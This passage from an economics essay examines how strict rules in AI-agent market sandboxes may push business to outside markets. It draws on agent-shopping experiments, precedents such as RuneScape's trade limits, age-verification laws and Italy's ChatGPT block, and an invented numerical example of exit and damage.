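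The operator may also take some of the extra value for itself. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes how a platform can raise its fees or send developers less work after they have spent money building agents for it. The developers cannot easily take that investment elsewhere. This also hurts the platform, because developers who expect it will build less, leaving other agents with fewer useful services to call on. The paper asks whether a platform could earn more by letting developers take their records with them, since they might then invest more. A developer's return gap therefore includes the charges it expects as well as those it already pays.

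Agents may also make people respond to smaller gaps. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that much of what keeps users on a platform is the work of leaving, such as moving old records and updating regular payments, and that agents could do this work at almost no cost. They could also keep a user active on several platforms at once. If moving costs in the worked example fell from $1 to 10 cents, the firm would need a gap of only 60 cents to leave, which is 3 cents more than the current gap.

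### Whether agents notice the gap

The argument so far requires that whoever chooses the market can see which one pays better, but an agent that takes the first acceptable offer may never find out.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The assistants had to search for businesses, question them, receive proposals and pay for one. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it met every requirement, and the assistants were instructed to find the cheapest one that did.

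Every model in the experiment strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never choosing the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

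These percentages do not show how much the customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when an assistant takes the first of three equally good offers. A more worrying result is that, in the restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell when assistants received 100 search results instead of three. It fell by about 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses led to poor early proposals, which the assistants then accepted.

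When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These models could compare a few good options but were bad at finding them. A firm that names two or three approved markets might therefore get sensible choices from an agent that would not have found those markets itself.

Models have improved a lot since 2025, but several studies from 2026 still find similar problems. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shop by operating websites. The agents often solved a purchasing problem on an ordinary version of a site but chose differently when the site tried to steer them. In a review of 200 attempts, agents that failed had often compared only a few visible products and settled for an acceptable one. Agents commonly said they had searched enough, whether or not they had. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026),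 a study of how sellers influence AI shoppers, also reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only if the model overcomes the first-proposal effect.

Training may help an agent capture more of the available gain. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained seller agent that received similar low bids from three buyers and pursued the one whose bid was slightly higher. It ignored another buyer who could have paid far more, and captured 1.5 percent of the available gain. After training, the agent first tried its list price on every buyer, found the one willing to raise its bid, and captured 84.7 percent. These figures come from individual transcripts, so they illustrate what training can do but do not measure its average effect.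 Even so, a firm with a lot of work has good reason to pay for such training.

An agent may also see only part of the gap. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 bought services from experts who knew more about what the buyers needed than the buyers did, as a mechanic knows more than a driver. The buying agents responded mostly to price and overlooked the profit margins that gave experts a reason to sell the wrong service, and widespread fraud followed. An agent like this would notice the $3.07 that the rules cost in the worked example but miss much of the $2.50 of protection, even if nobody had told it to minimise fees.

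Agents might also move together. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated 50 agents choosing trucking companies for 30 days, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, every model's most common first choice was the same company, which attracted up to 76 percent of requests. The concentration depended heavily on how many companies the platform listed, and replacing estimated ratings with true quality did not reduce it. The agents chose companies within one market, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with agents choosing between markets. If agents moved together there too, an operator would see little movement for a long time and then lose a large share of its business at once.

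For an operator, slow approvals may be the biggest risk. Suppose an agent asks for offers in the sandbox and in an outside market at the same time. If a person has to approve each inside offer, the outside offers will arrive first, and an agent with a strong first-proposal bias will usually take one. The delay in the worked example cost 50 cents per $100, but here the inside seller could lose the whole sale, even when staying inside would be better for the buyer.

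To measure how sensitive agents are to price, an operator could give them the same job with one inside offer and one outside offer, vary which arrives first, and lower the price of the later offer until the agent switches. An agent that sticks with the first offer until the second is $8 cheaper on a $100 job will not respond to a gap of 57 cents, though its principal or developer might when the monthly bill arrives.

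### When the gap is positive

In the worked example, whether the gap is positive depends heavily on whom the firm deals with. A firm that always hires the same trusted supplier gains almost nothing from verified identity, dispute settlement or special access. Its inside benefit is only the 50 cents of liability cover, so its gap is $2.57, enough to make it leave. A firm that hires mostly strangers might have five times as many new sellers to check and twice as many failed jobs. Its inside benefit would be $5.70, so under the same rules it would be $2.63 better off inside.

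Buyers and sellers can also have different gaps. The seller pays for the bond, while the buyer gets most of the protection. The seller recovers the cost if buyers pay at least 82 cents more per $100 for bonded work. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will earn a similar premium. But if the buyers' agents look mostly at price, as the GPT-5.1 agents did, they will not pay the premium, and the bond will widen the gap for honest sellers even when the buyers' principals would gladly have paid the premium.

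## What happened when other digital services tightened their rules

Online services resemble an agent market more than banks do, because their operators enforce many rules in software and users can often switch to another service within minutes. If Goodhart's argument applies to them, a stricter rule should push a lot of activity elsewhere when users can reach a close substitute and gain by using it, and much less when the substitute is missing or hard to reach.

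### RuneScape's trade limits

RuneScape is an online role-playing game run by the British company Jagex. Players collect gold and equipment, and until late 2007 they could trade them freely. Some businesses used automated characters, or bots, to gather gold and sold it to other players for real money, which was against the rules. The buyer paid outside the game, and the seller then handed over the gold in the game without taking anything in return there.

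Jagex could see only the second half of this exchange. In *Does trading suck?*, the game designer Raph Koster argues that an operator with this limited view can eradicate the trade only by stopping players from helping one another at all.

Jagex partly did this in December 2007. According to Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011), it blocked trades in which one side gained much more than the other and limited the stakes in duels. It also ended combat between players in an area called the Wilderness, where a seller could have let the buyer kill his character and take the gold. Engadget's *Massively's guide to RuneScape's wilderness and free trade* (2011) adds that Jagex capped the gold a player could gain or lose through trades every 15 minutes and moved most trading to a central exchange with built-in prices.

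*Trade margin increase*, a later notice by the game's lead designer, Mod Mark, tied the cap to a player's progress. A new account could gain or lose 5,000 coins every 15 minutes, and a paying member who had finished every quest could gain or lose 60,000. A gold seller with a new account would have needed 50 hours to deliver a million coins.

RuneScape gold can be used and traded only in RuneScape, so the gold trade had no close substitute outside the game. A seller could gather gold in a different game, but not for the same customers. Ordinary players could switch to plenty of other online games, but only by leaving their characters and wealth behind. Whether leaving was worthwhile depended on how much they minded losing large gifts and Wilderness combat, and how much bots had bothered them.

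About a year later, in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, Andrew Gower of Jagex acknowledged that some sales of gold for money continued. But he wrote that they were "MASSIVELY reduced" and that bots and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had seen. He gave no figures, and he was defending a very unpopular decision. Even if he was right, some gold sellers may have moved to other companies' games, which Jagex would not see in its own records.

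The effect on membership is even less clear. The fan-written RuneScape Wiki mentions an estimate of more than 60,000 cancelled memberships but gives no source. A count of cancellations would also leave out people who chose a different game from the start.

Jagex restored free trade and Wilderness combat in February 2011, after a referendum with more than 1.2 million votes. Jagex's *RuneScape Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011) put support at over 91 percent. Players had been asking for this for years. The difference in 2011 was that Jagex said its systems could now detect cheating quickly (Caoili, 2011). If that was true, Jagex could punish gold sellers without restricting everyone else's trades.

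Jagex later created a legal way to turn money into gold. As *An Important Message from Mod MMG* explains, a player could buy a token called a Bond from Jagex and trade it to another player for gold. The second player could then exchange the Bond for membership.

### Age checks for adult websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify that visitors were adults. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, the largest pornographic site, introduced an age check in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state with such a law. Its main competitor, XVideos, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws.

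All three of Goodhart's conditions held. XVideos offered much the same kind of free material, and anyone could switch to it immediately. Visitors could also keep using Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They gained from doing either, because in most of these states they could not otherwise use Pornhub.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to measure the response to state age-verification laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*. They estimated search levels in each state without the law, using states that had no such law but had similar search trends beforehand. In the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent below this estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent above it and searches for VPNs 23.6 percent above. The timing in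 Texas is further evidence that the restrictions caused the change. A court delayed the law there, and searches for Pornhub fell only after the delay ended and Pornhub left the state.

Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the first two percentages don't cancel out. If there had been 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, Pornhub would have lost 153 and XVideos would have gained 48. This gives a leak ratio of about a third, similar to the estimate for bank lending in Britain.

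But search data miss much of what happened. Google locates users by their internet address, so someone in Texas who reaches Pornhub through a VPN appears to be elsewhere. Searches for VPNs don't measure their use either, since somebody who has installed one has no reason to search for it again.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. The participants had installed tracking software that kept recording when they used a VPN, and the researchers knew their location from their registration details. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never complied. Of the other 50 hours, 30 stayed on the complying sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs, 10 moved to non-complying sites, and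 10 stopped.

The leak ratio therefore depends on whether the VPN hours count as inside or outside the perimeter. If they count as inside, the complying sites lost 20 hours and the others gained 10, a ratio of one half. But the laws were meant to make visitors go through an age check, and the VPN users avoided it. If their 30 hours count as outside, 50 hours left the perimeter and 40 reappeared outside it, a ratio of four-fifths. An operator would face the same question if firms kept trading in its sandbox but avoided one of its checks.

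Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on Pornhub after the block. Some of these people may have seen only the notice that the site was closed. If so, we would expect the time to fall as they learned about the block, but it stayed stable for the eight weeks of the study. The panel also missed private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices were desktop computers, although most visits to Pornhub are from phones.

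A more serious limitation is that the panel included only adults, while the laws were aimed at children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues say they can't tell whether the laws affected children more or less than adults.

Critics had worried that the laws would drive people to more dangerous sites. The study found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. Almost all the hours that people moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, which have the same owner. If agent markets behave similarly, an operator could learn a lot by watching the two or three largest markets outside its own.

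Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, with a check that let visitors prove their age without revealing who they were. Searches for Pornhub there fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 points across the states with laws. The scale is not reliable for comparing states, but these figures suggest that an age check may have put off almost as many people as a complete block. Visitors had such a good alternative that even a small inconvenience could make them leave.

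### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the block later that month after OpenAI responded to them. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and guides to reaching ChatGPT through a VPN soon appeared online. People who thought it worthwhile could therefore easily switch tools or get around the block.

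Most of the research on this episode measures programmers' output using records from GitHub, a website where they store and share code. An early paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), compared Italian programmers with those in Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. However, only about 2.4 percent of these programmers released anything on a given day, and broader measures of their work showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time finding ways around the block.

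They later replaced this paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It found that the block had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these programmers down, in which case they had little to gain from getting around the block. A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7 percent immediately after the block.

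None of these results shows how much use of ChatGPT continued. *Beyond Code* reports that searches for VPNs rose in Italy during the block and returned to normal afterwards, but these were searches by the whole population, and the 2024 paper calls its evidence of workarounds "tentative". *Beyond Code* also points out that workarounds would make the block look less harmful than it was, because some programmers counted as having lost ChatGPT would still have been using it. Similarly, if firms in an agent market quietly avoid a burdensome rule, an operator that looks only at their output may conclude that the rule places very little burden on them.

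### Anthropic's limits on outside tools

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked customers from using their Claude subscriptions through some other companies' tools. Subscriptions have a flat monthly fee set for human use, but these tools could run Claude automatically for hours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reported that some, including the coding tool OpenCode, had identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Anthropic's own software. Anthropic said it blocked the tools because they caused technical problems.

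Anthropic widened the restriction in April. The Decoder (2026) reported that subscriptions would no longer cover any use through outside tools, which customers would have to pay for separately. In May, Anthropic partly reversed this by giving subscribers a separately metered monthly credit for outside tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

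The conditions for leaving look favourable. Customers who ran agents for hours had the most to gain, since they had been getting a lot of computing for a flat fee, and OpenAI was openly trying to attract them. The tool's developer could also do much of the work of switching for them. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reported that OpenCode quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, so customers could keep the same tool and change the model behind it.

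PiunikaWeb also reported that some developers had cancelled their subscriptions, but gave no numbers. Nobody appears to have published usage figures from before and after either restriction, so there is no way to tell whether many customers left, paid the extra charge or ran fewer agents. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month in its data. This suggests that many developers had no second model already in use, but the data don't cover Claude subscribers, who pay Anthropic directly.

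### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off its new model Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 12 June 2026, days after launch, to comply with an American export-control order. *Claude Fable 5 is back* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that the model returned the next day. Customers couldn't get it anywhere else in the meantime, but they could use other companies' models or older versions of Claude. The agent-software blog Remote OpenClaw noted that Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. Many customers could therefore have found a substitute without leaving Anthropic.

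No usage figures for the suspension seem to be public either, and a simple comparison of June with July would be misleading. The model had been available for only a few days before the suspension, too short a time to establish a normal level of use. The terms also changed when it came back. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After 19 July, customers on the cheaper Pro plan had to pay for what they used. A fall in usage could reflect the new price even if nobody had moved to a competitor during the suspension.

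### How the cases compare

The table rates each case on Goodhart's three conditions. The two groups in RuneScape have separate rows because their alternatives were so different.

| Case | Close substitute? | Able to move? | Gain from moving? | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sellers in RuneScape | No | Only by selling gold from another game | Yes, if they could | Large fall, according to Jagex; no figures |
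| Ordinary RuneScape players | Partly | Yes, but without their characters | For some | Unsourced estimate of 60,000 cancellations |
| Visitors to adult websites | Yes | Yes | Yes | About four-fifths of the affected time continued without an age check |
| ChatGPT users in Italy | Yes, through a VPN | Yes | For some | More searches for VPNs; amount of use unknown |
| Claude subscribers with outside tools | Probably | Often | Yes, for heavy users | No usage figures |
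| Users of Claude Fable 5 | For some work | Yes | Yes, while it was suspended | No usage figures |

Only the adult websites clearly met all three conditions and had a well-measured response, and the shift there was large. The gold trade had no close substitute, and Jagex said it shrank greatly, though it didn't disappear. Both results fit Goodhart's argument. But two cases, one of which relies on Jagex's own account, can't show that the three conditions generally determine the size of a shift.

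Someone who already knows the outcome can also easily judge the conditions generously. Lang and colleagues partly avoided this by publicly registering their prediction in May 2023, before most of the laws took effect. They had seen the results from Louisiana, but the prediction could still have failed in the other states. They repeated the analysis with hundreds of combinations of dates, methods and states. About 98 percent of the estimates showed a fall for Pornhub, and a similar share showed a rise for XVideos.

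The three conditions also leave out capacity, which may be why the foreign bank branches in Britain replaced so much less of the lost business. A branch needs money and staff for every extra loan, whereas a website can serve many more visitors at little cost. Agent markets probably fall between the two, since developers can copy an agent in minutes but may take much longer to find enough trustworthy sellers.

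The cases also differ in who enforces the rule. Jagex could program the game to refuse a trade, while the states depended on websites to carry out age checks and had difficulty enforcing the requirement against a company in the Czech Republic. The operator of an agent market, like Jagex, could limit transfers of the agents' own currency, because that currency exists only on its system. Like the states, it would have more difficulty enforcing a rule that required human approval whenever an agent bought data, because the agent's principal could usually buy the same data directly from the seller.

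## Estimating the leak and judging whether it matters

Nobody seems to have measured how much business a rule has driven out of an agent sandbox. But an operator could estimate the leak in advance by checking which firms inside meet the condition for leaving and adding up the business they would move. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

### A rule that costs $3 a purchase

A sandbox has 1,000 firms, and each firm's agents make 1,000 purchases a month. The operator requires a person to approve every purchase, which costs the firm $3 each time in fees and delay. The benefits available only inside the sandbox are worth $1 a purchase to the firm, so the return gap is $2 a purchase.

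Connecting to an outside market costs a firm $12,000. Firms expect the rule to last 24 months, during which each would make 24,000 purchases, so connecting costs 50 cents a purchase. The outside market also does the job less well, and firms' losses from this would be spread evenly between zero and $4 a purchase.

A firm leaves if the $2 gap is greater than the 50-cent moving cost plus its own loss from using the substitute, so its loss must be below $1.50. Losses are spread evenly from $0 to $4, so 1.5 / 4, or 37.5 percent, of firms leave. That is 375 firms, and they take 375,000 purchases a month with them.

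The other 625 firms stay, but some of their purchases are no longer worth making. Suppose they buy 10 percent less, which is 62,500 fewer purchases a month. Purchases inside then fall by 437,500 while purchases outside rise by 375,000. The leak ratio is 375,000 / 437,500, or 0.86.

This is a little too high if the firms that left also buy less. They lose an average of 75 cents in quality on each purchase in the outside market. If a net cost of $2 makes firms inside buy 10 percent less, a loss of 75 cents might make the firms that left buy 3.75 percent less, and the leak ratio would be about 0.83.

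The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Firms that leave | Monthly fall inside | Monthly rise outside | Leak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 437,500 | 375,000 | 0.86 |
| Inside benefits are worth $2 | 12.5% | 212,500 | 125,000 | 0.59 |
| Moving costs $0.05 a purchase | 48.75% | 538,750 | 487,500 | 0.90 |
| Firms expect the rule to last 12 months | 25% | 325,000 | 250,000 | 0.77 |
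| The rule costs $6 a purchase | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| Firms that stay buy 40 percent less | 37.5% | 625,000 | 375,000 | 0.60 |

Doubling the inside benefits cuts exit by two-thirds. Only the part of the gap above the moving cost drives anyone out, and the extra dollar shrinks that part from $1.50 to 50 cents.

The last row shows that the leak ratio can fall a lot even if no more firms stay. The ratio compares what moved with what disappeared from the sandbox, so it doesn't measure the size of the leak, and an operator needs to know both. If one firm left and the other 999 carried on as before, the leak ratio would be 1.

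In this example, no firm leaves until the rule costs more than $1.50 a purchase, and all have left once it costs more than $5.50. In between, each extra dollar drives out another 250 firms. Real departures are unlikely to be this regular. Firms in the example lose an average of $2 by using the outside market. If every firm lost exactly $2, none would leave under the $3 rule, but all would leave once the rule cost more than $3.50. If half lost $1 and half lost $3, the average would be the same, but half would leave under the $3 rule.

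The example also assumes that the outside market has room for everyone, which may not have been true of the foreign bank branches in Britain. If the outside market could handle only 150,000 more purchases a month, 150 firms would move. The other 850 would stay and buy 10 percent less, and the leak ratio would be 0.64.

New firms have no moving cost, so they stay out if the substitute costs them less than the full $2 gap. That is true of 50 percent of new firms, while 37.5 percent of existing firms leave. Without the rule, all the new firms would have joined. If there are 400 new firms a year, 200 of them set up outside each year, and before the end of the second year they outnumber the 375 existing firms that left.

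### What the operator can measure

The operator can measure the delay and expense the rule adds fairly well by timing approvals and adding up fees. It can also count purchases inside, and the tamper-proof transaction record that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make this easier than in most existing markets. They also want every agent tied to a verified owner, so the operator could count firms instead of wallets. It could get a reasonable estimate of moving costs by paying a few firms to do real jobs outside.

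The 10 percent fall among firms that stay is harder to interpret because some of the 62,500 missing purchases may have moved outside undetected. If a third of them did, the leak ratio would rise from 0.86 to 0.90.

The operator would have to guess how long firms expect the rule to last, how much they value the inside benefits, and how many newcomers will never contact it. Trial jobs can show what the outside market offers today, but firms act on their beliefs about that market, which may be wrong. The rise in outside trade is the least well measured quantity. Even with a complete public list of payments, as with the x402 records, the amount of genuine trade can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

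So the operator should work with ranges. Suppose it thinks the inside benefits are worth between 50 cents and $1.50, and that the firm with the worst substitute would lose between $3 and $6 a purchase. In the most favourable combination, 17 percent of firms leave and the leak ratio is 0.67. In the least favourable, 67 percent leave and the ratio is 0.95. This is a poor forecast, but the operator may not need a better one if the rule is worth having at both ends of the range, which depends on what the rule is for.

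### Canary Wharf

Goodhart did not think every leak was bad. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that strict rules push business to unregulated firms, which the authorities know less about and which may manage their risks worse. But they argue that regulation aims to stop key institutions from overreaching and failing, not to prevent the business altogether. In a property boom, they write, a national regulator "ought to be thankful" if some of the lending goes elsewhere.

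One example is Canary Wharf, the office development in London's former docks. According to the appendix, foreign banks financed it, and British regulators were relieved. The developer, Olympia & York, ran out of money in May 1992, when Canary Wharf had bank debts of about $2.09 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Its lenders refused to put in more money, and the project went into administration.

But foreign banks were not the only lenders. Estates Gazette's *O&Y’s bankers* reported that Barclays and Lloyds had provided a £500 million loan and shared it with eight North American banks. *Canary Wharf banks ready to sell loans at huge loss* (Nisse, 1993) reported that 11 banks had lent £600 million, including about £60 million each from Barclays and Lloyds, and that brokers thought the loans might be worth less than 10p in the pound. The two British banks had made about a fifth of these loans,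 and each had reportedly set aside about £25 million to cover losses. That was little threat to banks of their size, so the regulators' relief was probably justified, although the example is less clear-cut than Goodhart made it seem.

The appendix also describes a case in which the authorities stepped in. Lightly regulated "fringe banks" did much of Britain's property lending in the early 1970s and collapsed with the property market in late 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue, known as the Lifeboat, for the sounder ones, even though the logic of Canary Wharf implied letting them fail. In 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks.

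The two cases differ in who would have suffered. North American banks and their shareholders took most of the losses on Canary Wharf, whereas the Bank of England evidently believed that letting all the fringe banks fail would damage the rest of the British system. A leak is welcome, then, if whoever takes the business can fail without hurting the people the rule is meant to protect. Whether that holds for agents depends on the purpose of the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues mention several purposes, including testing agents safely, protecting the human economy from failures inside the sandbox, and directing agents towards social goals.

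### Testing agents

An operator can learn how agents behave without hosting all of them, as long as it sees enough activity to reveal problems and that activity resembles what agents do elsewhere. In the worked example, 562,500 purchases a month remain. If a failure happens once in 100,000 purchases, the operator would see between five and six a month on average instead of ten, so it would still learn about the failure, but more slowly.

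A greater problem is that the firms that stay are not typical. Those with the closest substitutes leave, and they are likely to be buying routine things such as data or document summaries. The operator would be left with mostly specialised work, and might approve an agent it had barely tested on routine purchases. It could correct for this by paying some firms to bring routine work back, since a test needs only a sample of it.

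Even a small leak could matter when testing for general abilities that emerge only in a group of agents, if it removes the links that would reveal the group. To detect such abilities, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that solve tasks no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that work together. An operator can see these patterns only if the work passes through its market. If five agents cooperate and two of them work outside the market, the operator may see three unremarkable specialists.

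A sandbox's purpose might also be to keep untested agents away from the public. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors may have to pass through a sealed sandbox before release. A developer that skips the sandbox completely defeats this purpose for its own agent, no matter how many other developers use it.

### Shielding the human economy

Goodhart's reply is weakest here because a purchase that leaves an agent sandbox usually moves into the human economy, which the sandbox was supposed to protect. Property lending that moved from British to foreign banks, by contrast, moved away from the institutions that British regulators were protecting. Tomašev and colleagues note that the insulation a sandbox can provide depends partly on the share of all economic activity that passes through it.

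A rule can still be useful when the leak is large. Suppose that an unapproved purchase in the worked example does an average of $8 of damage to people other than the buyer, and that approval reduces this to $2. Before the rule, the million monthly purchases did $8 million of damage. After it, the 562,500 purchases inside do about $1.1 million. If the 375,000 purchases outside are as dangerous as before, they do $3 million. The total is then about $4.1 million, so the rule has roughly halved the damage despite a leak ratio of 0.86.

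The total damage would be higher than before the rule only if each purchase outside did more than about $18 of damage, or 2.3 times what a purchase inside did without the rule. That could happen if the sandbox had other protections, such as verified identities, that firms also gave up when they left. If the damage outside were $20 a purchase, the total would rise to $8.6 million, and the operator's rule would have made people less safe.

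The two ends of the earlier range help to show what the operator most needs to find out.

| Damage per purchase outside | 17% of firms leave | 37.5% leave | 67% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8, as before the rule | $2.8 million | $4.1 million | $5.9 million |
| $20 | $4.8 million | $8.6 million | $13.9 million |

Without the rule, the damage was $8 million. If the outside market is no more dangerous than the sandbox was before the rule, the rule reduces the damage at every level of exit in the table. If the outside market is much more dangerous, whether the rule reduces the damage depends on how many firms leave. In this case the operator would do better to spend money investigating the safety of the largest outside market than refining its forecast of exits.

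Averages can hide the danger that most concerns Tomašev and colleagues, a crash that spreads. A thousand agents buying from a thousand different websites may do some harm, but one agent's purchases are unlikely to trigger another's. If the same agents traded at high speed in a single outside market that nobody oversaw or could halt, they could recreate the original danger. So it matters whether the leaked business spreads out or concentrates in one place. In the case of the adult websites, it concentrated on two sites with the same owner.

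Business can also move outside the boundary while its risk stays inside, as happened when banks guaranteed their conduits. The operator might want a firm to take risky work outside, but only if the firm cannot bring the losses back in.

### Steering agents towards social goals

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "mission economy" for a market that rewards agents for working on a public problem, such as climate change or pandemics. If firms with no interest in the mission leave, they do the mission little harm, as long as the money for the rewards comes from elsewhere. Firms working on the mission have a reason to stay, because they can get the rewards only inside. In the formula for leaving, the rewards are part of b.

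If the operator pays for the mission by charging other members, exit matters a great deal. Suppose $1 of the $3 cost in the worked example is a levy for the mission. An operator that budgeted for a million purchases a month would expect $1 million but collect only $562,500. It might then raise the levy to $1.78 to cover the shortfall. But this would increase the return gap and drive out almost 200 more firms, so the operator would still collect less than $1 million.

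Tomašev and colleagues also propose using agent markets to share resources more fairly. Each user would get the same amount of the agents' currency, and their agents would bid for things like computing power or access to data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

A very small leak can defeat this purpose. If computing power is also sold outside for ordinary money, a rich user can spend the same currency as everyone else in the auction and then buy more outside. The auction could pass Dworkin's test when judged only by what it allocated, even though users who knew about the outside purchases would envy the rich user. Ten such users could do more to defeat the purpose than the exit of hundreds of firms that only wanted to buy groceries. They would barely change the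 leak ratio, because it counts purchases and not who makes them.

If the people who leave are those who gain from the scheme, fairness among those who remain would suffer less, but the result would be less representative. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the auction takes account only of people who participate, and that people who have no agents, or don't want to use them in such a market, would need some other arrangement. People who leave because of a burdensome approval rule would need one too.

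### Whether firms would rush back in a crisis

In the second stage of Goodhart's boundary problem, people rush to move their money back into the regulated sector during a crisis. Whether a similar rush would happen in agent markets depends on why people move their money back to banks.

*Managing Bank Liquidity Risk* (Gatev, Schuermann and Strahan, 2006) describes how this worked in October 1998, after the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Many large companies could no longer sell short-term debt to investors, so they drew on credit lines banks had already promised them. The banks could pay because nervous investors were moving money into bank accounts at the same time. The paper suggests that investors trusted the banks because of deposit insurance, emergency loans from the central bank, and a history of government support for large banks in trouble.

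Evidence from earlier crises supports this explanation. Pennacchi (2006), in *Deposit insurance, bank regulation, and financial system risks*, found that American banks could not count on such inflows before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, so being a bank, even a regulated one, was apparently not enough to attract them.

The rush was also slow to start in the crisis that prompted Goodhart's paper. *A Crisis of Banks as Liquidity Providers* (Mora and Acharya, 2014) found that core deposits, the more stable part of banks' funding, rose by only $90 billion in the first year of trouble, to mid-2008, no faster than before the crisis. More than 62 percent of deposits were uninsured at the start, and investors preferred government debt and funds that held it. Core deposits then rose by $272 billion in the third quarter of 2008, and by close to $800 billion in total by early 2009.

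Mora and Acharya conclude that explicit government backing was the key factor, since the authorities had raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 and fully insured some accounts. The timing doesn't test this cleanly, because the higher limit came in October, after the $272 billion had arrived, and the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September had frightened people out of other investments. But the slow first year shows that savers don't automatically move their money to banks when the banks themselves look unsafe.

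Firms as well as savers sought protection. Pennacchi (2009), in *Deposit Insurance*, notes that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, American Express and several insurers applied in 2008 to come under the rules for banks or savings institutions, largely to get access to insured funding. They had previously had good reason to stay outside the regulated perimeter.

Most sandbox proposals offer nothing that would attract such a rush. The closest is the bond in Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, which can pay for harm done on a particular job inside the sandbox but would not help a firm whose money was stuck in a failing market elsewhere.

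Firms also have less reason to hurry than bank depositors, who run because a bank can pay only the first to arrive. A firm that buys through agents can stop buying, and it gains nothing by doing so before its competitors. It has reason to act quickly only to recover stored balances, such as prepaid credit or an outside market's own token.

Firms could also return more slowly. Suppose a fraud in the outside market makes that market worth $1.50 less per purchase to every firm in the worked example. The firms have already paid to connect to it, so that cost no longer affects their choice. A firm returns if the outside market now costs it more than the $2 gap and it kept its sandbox account, which makes returning free. On these assumptions, 250 of the 375 firms would return. They would need about 225,000 approvals a month, 40 percent more than the operator was handling, and some might leave again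 because of the queue.

A crisis might even push firms out of the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow trading when it becomes unstable and, in the worst case, halt everything non-essential. A firm that expects a halt may want to finish its business elsewhere before the halt begins and exchange any of the agents' own currency it holds for ordinary money. This would be a run in the opposite direction from the one Goodhart described.

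An operator could create a refuge by promising that balances in the sandbox would always keep their value. This would be like offering deposit insurance, and the operator would have reason to expect Goodhart's full cycle. It would also need to be able to keep its promise. Pennacchi argues that because banks tend to fail together, a private deposit insurer might need a lot of capital to be credible, whereas a government can tax and print money. A private company running an agent market could not raise money in either of those ways.

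## Choosing a response to a leak

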